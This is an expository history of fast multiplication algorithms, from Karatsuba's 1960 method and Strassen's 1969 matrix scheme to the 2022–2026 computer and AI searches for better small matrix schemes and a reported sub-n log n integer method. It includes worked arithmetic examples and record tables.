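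Computers changed this. On his blog, Henry (2025) writes that Karatsuba's method becomes faster in practice at about 10^96. A computer works with whole machine words instead of single digits, and 10^96 fills only ten 32-bit words, so this is not as far beyond the break-even point in the table as it sounds. In 1952 Raphael Robinson used an early computer to find primes of up to 687 digits, so by then at least one person had a real use for faster multiplication of long numbers. Karatsuba found his method eight years later.

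### The question or the trick

Before there were machines to do arithmetic, probably nobody had an opinion on whether multiplying two n-digit numbers had to take about n² steps, although Murtagh writes that mathematicians had suspected this since antiquity. To suspect it, they would have had to think of the number of steps a method takes as something that grows with the length of the numbers, and hardly anyone wrote about arithmetic that way then. What they had yet to discover was probably the question of whether a faster method existed.

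The week in 1960 is the best evidence for this view. The trick is also much older in another form, if Roughgarden is right to trace it to Gauss. The product of two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, has the parts ac − bd and ad + bc, and the same identity gives both with three multiplications instead of four. The large saving comes from splitting very long numbers into pieces and applying the trick to the pieces, and then to the pieces of the pieces, which someone who only wants to multiply two complex numbers has no reason to do.

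Charles Babbage came closer. In his 1864 memoirs, he described how his planned calculating machine could multiply numbers too long for it by splitting them in half, and he gave the formula with all four products. He also cared about how long calculations took. But he apparently thought of splitting as a way to fit large numbers into the machine, and never looked for a formula with fewer multiplications.

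The trick itself may also have been hard to find. Murtagh points out that multiplying 12 by 34 this way involves adding the 1 and the 2 in 12, which is "hardly a natural thing to do". Kolmogorov considered the question and got the answer wrong. Others at the seminar heard the conjecture on the same day, and the story names only one person who refuted it. Karatsuba's success within a week is also a single case, and people retell it because it was quick. Kolmogorov may have believed the conjecture for years before he announced it, and those years should count as well as the week.

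Even so, a few years and a few dozen people are very little compared with three centuries. The missing question seems to have been the larger obstacle, but even a cleverer person would have had little reason to ask it before computers, when the answer would have been a curiosity. Babbage is the exception. If he had been sharper, he might well have found the method a century early, though for a machine he never finished.

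### From Toom to n log n

Better methods followed soon after Karatsuba disproved the conjecture. Andrei Toom, also at Moscow State University, submitted *The complexity of a scheme of functional elements simulating the multiplication of integers* (1963) eleven months after the journal received Karatsuba's result. Toom treated each number as a polynomial whose coefficients are blocks of digits. If each number has three blocks, the product is a polynomial of degree four, and its values at five points determine it. Five multiplications therefore replace nine, and the exponent falls to log₃ 5, about 1.465. With r blocks the exponent is log_r(2r − 1), which approaches 1 as r grows, but the number of extra additions grows too.

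Karatsuba's method is the case r = 2. The product (ax + b)(cx + d) equals bd at x = 0 and (a + b)(c + d) at x = 1, and its leading coefficient is ac. These three numbers determine the polynomial. The identity looks much less strange as an example of fitting a polynomial through points, which mathematicians had been doing since Newton's time.

The next step used the fast Fourier transform. Multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 without carrying gives column totals of 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The totals are a convolution of the two sets of digits, so a computer can calculate them quickly with fast transforms. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) does this with an eight-point transform that avoids rounding errors by keeping only remainders after division by 337. In 1971, six years after Cooley and Tukey's paper, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used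 transforms of this kind to multiply n-digit numbers in on the order of n log n log log n steps. They conjectured that the number of steps needed was on the order of n log n.

After that, progress slowed a great deal. In 2007 Martin Fürer replaced the log log n with K^(log* n), where K is a constant and log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2018), in *Faster integer multiplication using short lattice vectors*, lowered K to 4, after earlier values of 8, 6 and 5.66. For numbers with 10^80 digits, log log n is about 5 and 4^(log* n) is 256, so at face value the newer bound is worse at any length that could physically exist. In 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven removed the factor altogether, in a proof published as *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021).

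| Year | Found by | Cost of multiplying n-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 |
| 1963 | Toom | n^(1+ε), for any ε above 0 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n |
| 2007 | Fürer | n log n · K^(log* n) |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n |

The number of steps fell from n² to nearly n log n within eleven years of the seminar, but removing the last small factor took another 48 years. A well-posed question led quickly to the easy results, but the hard ones still took a long time. Demand for faster methods also faded. According to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), the 1971 method is only practical for numbers of tens of thousands of bits or more. Henry puts the threshold for the n log n method at 2^(1729^12), a number with about 7 × 10^38 binary digits.

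### Below n log n

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers produced by an unreleased AI model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Item 109 in Fortnow's list of the computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), is a method for multiplying whole numbers in n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is a tiny positive number. Most experts had thought that n log n was the minimum.

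David Harvey, one of the two inventors of the n log n method, responded with *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He wrote that most of the other results "were at least supposed to be true". He gives the original κ as 2^−182, while Gasarch gives it as 2^−82 in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). Both values are tiny, but Harvey calls the improvement enormous. For long enough numbers, any fixed positive power of log n exceeds log log n, and Fürer's celebrated gain was smaller than log log n.

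The new method still transforms, multiplies and transforms back, but its transforms take less computation. As vitalik.eth explains, it arranges the data in a grid with many dimensions, each a different prime number in length, and runs the short transforms along all the dimensions at once. Much of the work consists of Walsh transforms, which put 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and apply one simple operation along each axis in turn. Doing a huge batch of these together takes slightly less computation than doing them one by one, but the batches have to be so large that the method has no practical use.

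Harvey hadn't read the papers through. He spent two weeks questioning another AI model about them and concluded on 20 October that the result was plausible. Five days later Gasarch reported that outside contributors had verified the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Other people were already improving κ. By 14 October, Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026) had raised it to 0.0000413 in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, assuming OpenAI's framework. 1337isnot1337, a contributor to the same open project, later raised it to 0.003 in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, under the same assumption. Even the larger value would save less than 2% on numbers with 10^80 digits. But the improvements followed one another quickly, as they had from 1960 to 1963, this time over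 weeks instead of years.

The new method builds directly on the n log n one, so its discovery was delayed by at most seven years. The belief that n log n was optimal may have caused part of the delay, since few people search for something they think is impossible. Gasarch suggests that tidy bounds look final, and n² was tidy too. There were also better reasons to believe n log n was optimal. In 2019 Peyman Afshani and colleagues showed that a well-known conjecture about sending data through networks would make n log n a lower bound for circuits. *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (2025) linked multiplication to swapping the rows and columns of a table on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes on tapes. If that swap is as slow as people expected, multiplication on a Turing machine can't beat n log n. Harvey notes that the new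 bound holds for both circuits and Turing machines, so both assumptions must be wrong.

On 24 November OpenAI went further, with a result on the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a Lean-checked proof that a transform of N readings needs about N√(log N) additions and multiplications, and that this many are enough, apart from arbitrarily small powers of log N. The same exponent applies to multiplying polynomials. For a million readings, the new method would use at most four or five times fewer operations than the FFT, before overheads. The lower bound doesn't carry over to multiplying whole numbers, because that can be done without a Fourier transform. For whole numbers, nobody has proved much more than that one has to read all the digits.

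## Strassen's multiplication of matrices, 1969

Before Volker Strassen worked with Schönhage on multiplying whole numbers, he found a similar shortcut for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. People use large matrices to solve many equations at once, as in weather forecasting or bridge design, and multiplying the matrices often takes up much of a program's running time.

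The 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) stands for a rule that turns two numbers x and y into ax + by and cx + dy. Multiplying it by a second matrix, with rows (e, f) and (g, h), gives the single rule that has the same effect as applying the second matrix and then the first. Its entries are

- top left: ae + bg
- top right: af + bh
- bottom left: ce + dg
- bottom right: cf + dh

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications and four additions. For two n-by-n matrices, each of the n² entries in the product takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, for a total of n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions. Doubling n makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

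### Seven products

*Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal* (Strassen, 1969), a three-page paper, showed how to get the same four entries from seven multiplications. The right-hand column below gives a worked example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| P₂ | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
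| P₃ | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| P₄ | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| P₅ | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| P₆ | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| P₇ | (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the answer:

| Entry | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇ | 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19 |
| Top right | P₃ + P₅ | −2 + 24 = 22 |
| Bottom left | P₂ + P₄ | 35 + 8 = 43 |
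| Bottom right | P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆ | 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50 |

The top right entry is the easiest to check:

P₃ + P₅ = a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

The unwanted ah terms in the two products cancel. The top left entry works the same way, but with four products. These expand to twelve terms, ten of which cancel, leaving ae + bg.

Bläser counts 18 additions and subtractions in the scheme. With the seven multiplications, that makes 25 steps, compared with 12 for the ordinary method, so the scheme is not worth using to multiply two 2-by-2 tables of numbers.

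### Blocks inside blocks

The saving comes from large matrices. Cut each of two 4-by-4 matrices into four 2-by-2 blocks, and the letters a to h can stand for the blocks instead of for numbers. The formulas then need seven multiplications of blocks, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, so the total is 49 instead of 64. (Machine searches have since found schemes with 48.)

This works only if the formulas stay true when the letters stand for matrices, and matrices don't obey the rule that ab = ba. Rotating a picture a quarter turn and then stretching it sideways gives a different result from stretching it first. In the numerical example, swapping the two matrices changes the top left entry from 19 to 23. Strassen's products always keep the letters from the first matrix on the left and those from the second on the right, so his method doesn't depend on the rule. Shmuel Winograd's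 slightly earlier method replaces about half of the multiplications with additions. *A brief history of matrix product* (2012) shows that this method does depend on the rule, so it works on numbers but not on blocks.

Each halving replaces one matrix multiplication with seven of half the size and 18 block additions, so by the divide-and-conquer rule the number of operations grows like n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The extra additions make the method slower on small matrices. On 4-by-4 matrices, it saves 15 multiplications but requires 150 more additions. If multiplications and additions count equally, splitting starts to help at 16-by-16. The totals below assume that splitting stops when it no longer helps.

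| Size | Ordinary method | Strassen's method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 960 | 960 | none |
| 16 | 7,936 | 7,872 | 1% |
| 64 | 520,192 | 436,416 | 16% |
| 256 | 33.5 million | 22.2 million | 34% |
| 1,024 | 2.15 billion | 1.10 billion | 49% |

Strassen also designed his method to stop splitting the matrices at blocks with between 16 and 32 rows. He proved that the total number of arithmetic operations then stays below 4.7·n^(log₂ 7), compared with about 2n³ for the ordinary method.

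His title refers to a larger consequence, which is that Gaussian elimination is not the fastest way to solve a system of linear equations. Elimination, the standard method, uses the first equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then repeats with the remaining equations, which takes on the order of n³ steps for n equations. Strassen showed that one can invert a matrix, which solves the system, by inverting two matrices of half the size and doing six half-size multiplications. A faster multiplication therefore speeds up the inversion too, provided that the smaller inverses exist. In 1965 V. V. Klyuyev and N. I. Kokovkin-Shcherbak had proved that elimination is optimal among methods that work only with whole rows and whole columns. Strassen's method combines entries from different rows and columns, so their proof didn't apply to it.

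### How Strassen found it

Strassen doesn't explain in the paper where the formulas came from. The usual story is that he found them while trying to prove that no such formulas existed. According to the mathematician J. M. Landsberg (2007), he was ruling out seven-product methods one kind after another when he arrived at one that worked. *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) adds that he wanted to show that the ordinary method was optimal for every size, and began with 2-by-2 matrices because he expected the general proof to be hard. In some versions he also replaced every number with its remainder after division by 2, so that he only had to consider 0 and 1.

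These accounts all come from other people, decades later, and Lewis (2021), in the anthology *Ideas That Created the Future*, says only that Strassen "may have been" looking for a lower bound. The story is probably true, though, since it fits what Strassen has said about himself. In a talk called *Probability, Algorithms and Complexity* (Strassen, 2010), he recalled that lower bounds had always intrigued him more than algorithms. He said he was inspired in the 1960s by Alexander Ostrowski's work on the fewest operations needed to evaluate a polynomial, and by Stephen Cook and Stål Aanderaa's lower bound for multiplying whole numbers. The story also makes the discovery less mysterious, because anyone trying to rule out seven products has to work out what seven products could look like.

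Strassen found the results in the statistics department at Berkeley, and in the paper's acknowledgements he thanked Cook for encouragement and the statistician David Brillinger for "inspiring discussions". Cook had worked on fast multiplication of whole numbers. Brillinger, who visited Berkeley in 1967–68, recalls in *A Conversation with David R. Brillinger* (2012) that he was in the room in 1963 when Tukey showed a class how to factor a Fourier transform. He had also been at the 1962 congress in Stockholm where Kolmogorov lectured on Karatsuba's result, though he may not have heard that lecture. Strassen doesn't record what he and Brillinger discussed, but he was clearly among people who knew that an obvious-looking method could be far from the best.

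### Why six products are too few

In a method of Strassen's kind, each multiplication is of a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second. The *rank* of a matrix format is the smallest number of multiplications such a method can use. Strassen's formulas show that the rank for 2-by-2 matrices is at most seven. Winograd and, independently, John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr proved that six multiplications aren't enough, so the rank is exactly seven.

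Part of the reason six products aren't enough is easy to see. Suppose they were. Requiring three of the left-hand factors to be zero puts three conditions on the four entries of the first matrix, so some nonzero matrix satisfies them. For that matrix, the answer depends only on the other three products, and so on only three numbers calculated from the second matrix. But if the first matrix is invertible, meaning that some other matrix reverses its effect, the four entries of the answer can take any values, and three numbers can't determine them. The argument fails when the chosen matrix isn't invertible, and most of a full proof along these lines has to deal with that case.

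Landsberg (2004), in *The Border Rank of the Multiplication of 2×2 Matrices Is Seven*, proved that six products can't even get arbitrarily close to the right answer for every pair of matrices. Hans de Groote had shown in 1978 that every seven-product method is Strassen's in different coordinates, so in this sense there was only one such method to find.

### The wait since 1858

Arthur Cayley's 1858 memoir set out the algebra of matrices, including the product. Strassen's formulas require only this and school algebra, so the discovery lag is 110 years if we take the memoir as the earliest feasible date. Lewis writes that any high-school student might have found the seven products while scribbling between classes, and that nobody did because nobody had a reason to try.

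For most of that time, Strassen's method would have saved very little work. A clerk who takes ten seconds over each addition or multiplication needs 22 hours to multiply two 16-by-16 matrices, and the method would save eleven minutes. The 16-by-16 estimate understates the saving, because multiplying by hand is slower than adding. If a multiplication takes as long as ten additions, the method helps even at 4-by-4 and saves about 12% of the time at 8-by-8. But few people multiplied even 8-by-8 matrices by hand, and the method would have required them to keep track of many more intermediate results.

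The need to solve equations was much older. Chinese mathematicians described elimination by the third century, according to the 2016 University of Oxford lecture *Who Invented the Great Numerical Algorithms?* But the systems people solved were small. In 1949 the economist Wassily Leontief used Harvard's Mark II computer for 56 hours to solve 42 equations, and at that size Strassen's method would have saved almost nothing. The IBM 7090, a leading scientific computer of 1960, could hold 32,768 numbers in its main memory, just enough for three 100-by-100 matrices. At that size, Strassen's method multiplies matrices in 18% fewer steps but needs extra memory for the intermediate blocks.

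People who wanted to know the answer for its own sake were also rare until late in the period. Ostrowski published his question about polynomials in 1954. Klyuyev and Kokovkin-Shcherbak were counting the steps of elimination by 1965, and Winograd's report is from November 1967. *Matrix Multiplication and Fast Fourier Transforms*, a Bell Labs paper from July 1968, applied the trick behind the fast Fourier transform to other matrices, by splitting a matrix into factors that need less arithmetic to multiply by. Strassen's paper reached its journal that December. So within about four years several people had looked for savings in this kind of arithmetic, after a century in which hardly anyone had.

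### Whether the formulas were hard to find

Strassen's formulas look arbitrary, but later mathematicians have found ways to make them seem natural. In *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* (2017), Grochow and Moore start with an equilateral triangle and draw an arrow from its centre to each corner. The three arrows add up to zero, and they are spread evenly enough that one can rebuild any other arrow from its projections onto them.

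Writing matrix multiplication in terms of these arrows gives 27 products, one for each way of choosing three corners in order with repeats allowed. This is far more than the standard eight. Grochow and Moore replace some of the arrows with differences between two arrows. Any product that uses the same corner twice now contains the difference between an arrow and itself, which is zero, so only the six products with three different corners remain. Because the arrows add up to zero, nearly all the resulting errors cancel, and a seventh product, Strassen's P₁ = (a + d)(e + h), corrects the rest. *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* (Jacob, 2025) reaches the same arrangement of one special product and six others in a different way.

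The formulas have a lot of symmetry. In *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm*, Burichenko (2014) found 36 transformations that leave them unchanged, or 72 on a broader definition. In *Strassen's algorithm via orbit flip graphs*, Ikenmeyer and Moosbauer (2025) used only six symmetries to prove without calculation that seven products are enough.

These explanations don't show that the scheme was always within reach, because all of these mathematicians knew that the answer was seven before they started, and explaining a known formula is a different task from finding it. Even with that knowledge, the triangle argument took until 2017. Grochow and Moore complain that most earlier explanations relied on improvised constructions or on calculations that don't explain much.

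Before 1968, a mathematician could have found a reason to try seven products by counting adjustable numbers. An unrestricted rule that combines four numbers with four others to give four results, as 2-by-2 matrix multiplication does, has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 coefficients. One product of Strassen's kind has ten adjustable numbers: four for each of its two factors and four for how much it contributes to each result, minus two because rescaling the factors changes nothing. Six products have 60 adjustable numbers, which is too few to match 64 coefficients, and seven have 70. So one should expect seven products to be enough for nearly every rule of this shape, at least approximately. Landsberg points out that simple algebraic geometry could have revealed this in advance, and Italian geometers had the tools by the 1910s. The count doesn't produce the formulas, however.

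A computer search is a better test of how hard the formulas were to find. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* reports that in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program descended from one that plays the board game Go, rediscovered Strassen's scheme within minutes of finishing its training. A much simpler search would also work. If one keeps only remainders after division by 2, there are 15 possible left-hand factors and 15 right-hand ones, so 225 possible products. These make about 5 trillion sets of seven, but the search need only go through the 1.87 million sets of three. For each set of three, it forms all 127 sums that can be made from those products and the four entries one wants to compute, and checks whether four of the sums are single products that complete the set.

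If each check took twenty steps, a computer doing 10,000 steps a second would finish in under six days, and much sooner if the search used the symmetries of the problem. A small further search would restore the plus and minus signs needed for ordinary numbers. So someone with access to a large computer in 1960 could have found the scheme within a week or two of deciding to look for it.

Karatsuba's 1960 method gave researchers a good reason to look for a faster way to multiply matrices. It already used the whole strategy of saving one multiplication on a small case and then applying the saving to blocks. The next eight years look like avoidable delay, since a sharper researcher who knew his result could have immediately asked whether the same saving was possible for matrices. Before 1960, that researcher would also have had to think of the strategy.

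### From paper to practice

Specialists recognized the result in little more than a year. By March 1970 Richard Brent at Stanford had written *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (Brent, 1970), a report with working programs, an analysis of rounding errors and a search for further methods.

Regular use took far longer. Twenty-one years after Strassen's paper, an implementation for matrices of any shape on Cray supercomputers was still worth a journal article, *Using Strassen's Algorithm to Accelerate the Solution of Linear Systems* (Bailey, Lee and Simon, 1990). Part of the work was reducing the extra memory that the method needs. The University of Oxford lecture on 29 great numerical algorithms invented up to 2000 includes the fast Fourier transform but not Strassen's method.

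One obstacle is that the real crossover is much higher than 16, usually a thousand rows or more. Modern processors multiply and add in a single operation, so replacing a multiplication with extra additions saves them little time. They also spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Ordinary multiplication of large blocks uses each fetched number many times, while Strassen's additions use it once or twice. Programmers have also spent decades tuning the ordinary method to each new chip. When programs do use Strassen's method, they split the matrix only a few times. Each split removes at most an eighth of the work, so three splits save at most a third.

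The other obstacle is accuracy. Take a = 1, b = 0, f = 0.001 and h = 1,000,000 on a machine that keeps seven digits. The top right entry should be af + bh = 0.001, and the ordinary method gets it right. Strassen's method first calculates f − h, which is −999,999.999 and rounds to −1,000,000. Then P₃ is −1,000,000 and P₅ is 1,000,000, so their sum is 0 instead of 0.001.

The error in Strassen's method is tiny compared with the largest entry in the matrices, which is good enough for many purposes, but the method isn't safe when every small entry must be accurate. Errors can also build up as the matrices grow. If the smallest block size is fixed, each doubling of the matrices' dimensions multiplies the worst-case error bound by about 12, compared with 4 for the ordinary method, although typical errors are much smaller than these bounds.

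As of 2026, the matrix routines that most scientific programs call still generally use the ordinary method. Some libraries offer Strassen's as an option, and IBM has long included a version in its scientific library. *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (Ikenmeyer and Lysikov, 2017) says that people use his method for large matrices but almost never implement anything more sophisticated. The method is best suited to exact calculations, such as those with whole numbers or remainders, because nothing is rounded and so the second obstacle disappears. Software for algebra and number theory switches to it automatically once the matrices are large enough.

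## Computer searches for better ways to multiply small matrices, 2022 to 2026

Two rounds of Strassen's formulas multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. That record stood for decades, until computer searches lowered it to 47 in one kind of arithmetic and 48 in another. 3-by-3 matrices don't split into halves, but in 1976 Julian Laderman found, by hand, a way to multiply them with 23 multiplications. His record still stands after half a century of attempts to beat it.

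### A scheme as a sum of simple patterns

The rank of a format is the fewest multiplications that a method like Strassen's needs. Formats can also be rectangular. In the format 3×4×7, a matrix with 3 rows and 4 columns multiplies one with 4 rows and 7 columns.

Part of finding a scheme is keeping track of which products belong in which entries of the answer. Suppose the first 2-by-2 matrix has entries a, b, c, d and the second has e, f, g, h. A table can record the products, with one cell for every choice of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A cell holds 1 if that entry of the answer should contain the product of the two chosen matrix entries, and 0 otherwise. For example, the top right entry of the answer is af + bh, so the cells (a, f, top right) and (b, h, top right) hold 1. Mathematicians call a three-way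 table like this a tensor.

Each multiplication in a scheme adds a simple pattern of numbers to an empty table. Strassen's P₅ is (a + b)h, which he adds to the top right entry and subtracts from the top left. This puts +1 at (a, h, top right) and (b, h, top right), and −1 at (a, h, top left) and (b, h, top left). Of these four positions, only (b, h, top right) should end up with a 1, so other products have to cancel the remaining three, as P₃ does at (a, h, top right).

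A scheme with r multiplications is a set of r patterns that add up to the full table, and the rank is the smallest possible r. Each cell of the table gives one equation, and researchers call these the Brent equations, after Brent's 1970 report. The unknowns are the coefficients that set how much of each input entry goes into each product and how much of each product goes into each entry of the answer.

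| Matrices | Equations | Multiplications | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 | 64 | 7 | 84 |
| 3-by-3 | 729 | 23 | 621 |
| 4-by-4 | 4,096 | 48 | 2,304 |
| 5-by-5 | 15,625 | 93 | 6,975 |

A computer can check a proposed scheme almost instantly by putting the scheme's numbers into the equations. The check is exact if those numbers are whole numbers or fractions.

Solving the equations is much harder. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind note that mathematicians have had fast methods for the same problem on two-way tables for over two centuries. For three-way tables the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve a huge class of other problems that seem intractable. The plain search finds Strassen's scheme by going through 1.87 million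 sets of three products. To find a 3-by-3 scheme with 23 multiplications, it would have to go through about 10^65 sets of fourteen, even if the only coefficients allowed were 0 and 1.

### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi and colleagues published AlphaTensor in October 2022. It treats the search as a single-player game, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) summarises. The player starts with the full table and on each move subtracts a chosen pattern. The game ends when every cell is zero. The moves then form a correct scheme with one multiplication per move, so a shorter game gives a better scheme.

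The game is hard because each turn offers so many possible moves. For 4-by-4 matrices, even with coefficients limited to 0 and 1, there are about 280 trillion patterns to choose from, while a Go player never has more than 361 places to put a stone. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position is. It looks ahead from those moves, chooses one, and trains the network on the results.

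AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, which keeps only the remainders after division by 2. Cancelling is easier there because an unwanted product that appears twice disappears, whereas with ordinary numbers it adds up to twice the product. A scheme with whole-number coefficients always works modulo 2, but a scheme that works modulo 2 often fails with ordinary numbers, and nobody has converted one with 47 multiplications.

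For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor improved some rectangular formats, such as 3×4×5, but left the count for 4×4 matrices at 49 multiplications. Much of the press missed this limitation, as Fortnow complained in his blog post *Alpha Tensor* (2022).

AlphaTensor also reduced the multiplication count for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 with a different search method. They described the method that December in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), and by then it had also lowered the 5-by-5 count for ordinary numbers.

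### Walking from scheme to scheme

Kauers and Moosbauer begin with a scheme that already works, for example the ordinary method, and change it a little at a time without ever breaking it. The basic change is a *flip*, which applies to two products with a factor in common. The ordinary method for 2-by-2 matrices adds ae to the top left entry and af to the top right. Both products contain a, so a flip can replace them with

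- a(e + f), added to the top left
- af, added to the top right and subtracted from the top left.

The top left entry now gets ae + af − af, which is still ae. A single flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but it changes which products share a factor. Sometimes two products end up with both factors the same, and one multiplication can then replace both.

The program makes random flips, often millions of them, and merges products whenever it can. In the flip graph of the title, each scheme is a point and each flip is a line between two points. The search can get stuck at a scheme where no two products share a factor. In 2024 Yamato Arai and colleagues added a move that replaces two products with three. This lets the search leave a dead end, but adds a multiplication that it must later remove. With this move, the search can get from any scheme to any other, according to *GPU-Accelerated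 Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026).

Moosbauer and Michael Poole then restricted the walk to symmetric schemes. Three lists of coefficients describe each multiplication in a scheme: one for its left factor, one for its right factor, and one for where the result goes. The lists play interchangeable roles, and a symmetric scheme as a whole stays the same when those roles are rotated. This restriction excludes most schemes but leaves a far smaller space to search. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), they reduced 5-by-5 from 97 multiplications to 93, and 6-by-6 from 160 to 153, for ordinary numbers. The 6-by-6 scheme uses one multiplication too many to beat Strassen's exponent of 2.807. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, started more walks from the new schemes and improved several rectangular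 formats.

### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's next system, which it announced in May 2025, works one level up. AlphaTensor looks for schemes, while AlphaEvolve looks for a computer program that is good at looking for schemes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, gave it a standard numerical program to start from. That program fills the lists of coefficients with random numbers, measures how far the patterns are from adding up to the table, and nudges all the numbers in the direction that reduces the error. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

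1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model writes a change to the code. The team used two of Google's models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. A checker runs the changed program on several matrix formats from many random starting points. The score depends on the fewest multiplications it reaches and on how often it gets there.
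5. The program goes into the database with its score. The database keeps a varied collection of good programs, because the descendants of a second-best program sometimes turn out better.

The checker rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before testing the scheme, so only an exactly correct scheme passes. A nonsensical suggestion from the language model wastes only computing time.

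In one example, the program went through 15 successive changes. The language model added random noise to the numbers, a penalty for values far from a whole or half number, and a step that replaces some values at random to help when the search gets stuck. An experienced programmer might think of any of these, but finding a combination that works takes a lot of trial and error.

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 formats. AlphaEvolve matched the best known count in 38, improved it in 14, and fell short in two. The improvements were between one and three multiplications each. The last column below gives the exponent that each scheme would have if used recursively, where Strassen's formulas give 2.807. (For a rectangular format, this means using the scheme in three orientations in turn.)

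| Format | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3 | 23 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 2.805 |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 | 2.822 |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |
| 5×5×5 | 93 | 93 | 2.816 |

The 14 results aren't all independent, since 4×4×8 is simply 4×4×4 done twice. Only three of them beat Strassen's exponent: 3×4×6, 3×4×7 and 4×4×4.

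### The first improvement in 56 years?

The 4-by-4 result, a scheme with complex coefficients, made the headlines. Novikov and colleagues called it "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Readers soon objected that a method with 48 multiplications was older than Strassen's paper.

That method is Winograd's, from 1968. An entry of the answer is a row of the first matrix times a column of the second, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄. Winograd rewrote the terms in pairs:

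x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

With the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4), this gives 5 × 5 − 2 − 12 = 11, which equals 3 + 8. A single entry computed this way takes three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on the row, so all four entries in that row of the answer can share it. Likewise, all four entries in a column can share y₁y₂. The 16 entries need two new multiplications each, the four rows two each, and the four columns two each, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

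Multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂, where the answer needs x₂y₂. The order doesn't matter for numbers, but it does for blocks, so the trick can't be used recursively. His products also mix entries of both matrices in one factor, so they don't fit the definition of rank. Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be applied recursively. The objection is therefore valid against the headline but not against the result, because until 2024 nobody had published a recursive method with fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary or complex numbers.

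A more serious problem for the claim is that Igor Kaporin published a recursively applicable 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. He found it by applying nonlinear least squares, an established numerical method, to the Brent equations. So a researcher using conventional tools ended the wait since Strassen after 55 years.

The scheme with 48 multiplications did not set a record for the exponent either. Dario Bini and colleagues had reached 2.780 by 1979, using a less direct construction. Another scheme for small matrices, which A. V. Smirnov published in 2013, uses 40 multiplications for the 3×3×6 format and gives 2.774.

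### Getting rid of the complex numbers

An advantage of AlphaEvolve's scheme over Kaporin's became clear a month later, when Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed its complex coefficients in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2026, first released in June 2025). Complex coefficients are a nuisance in practice because multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four ordinary multiplications, which far outweighs the one multiplication in 49 that the scheme saves.

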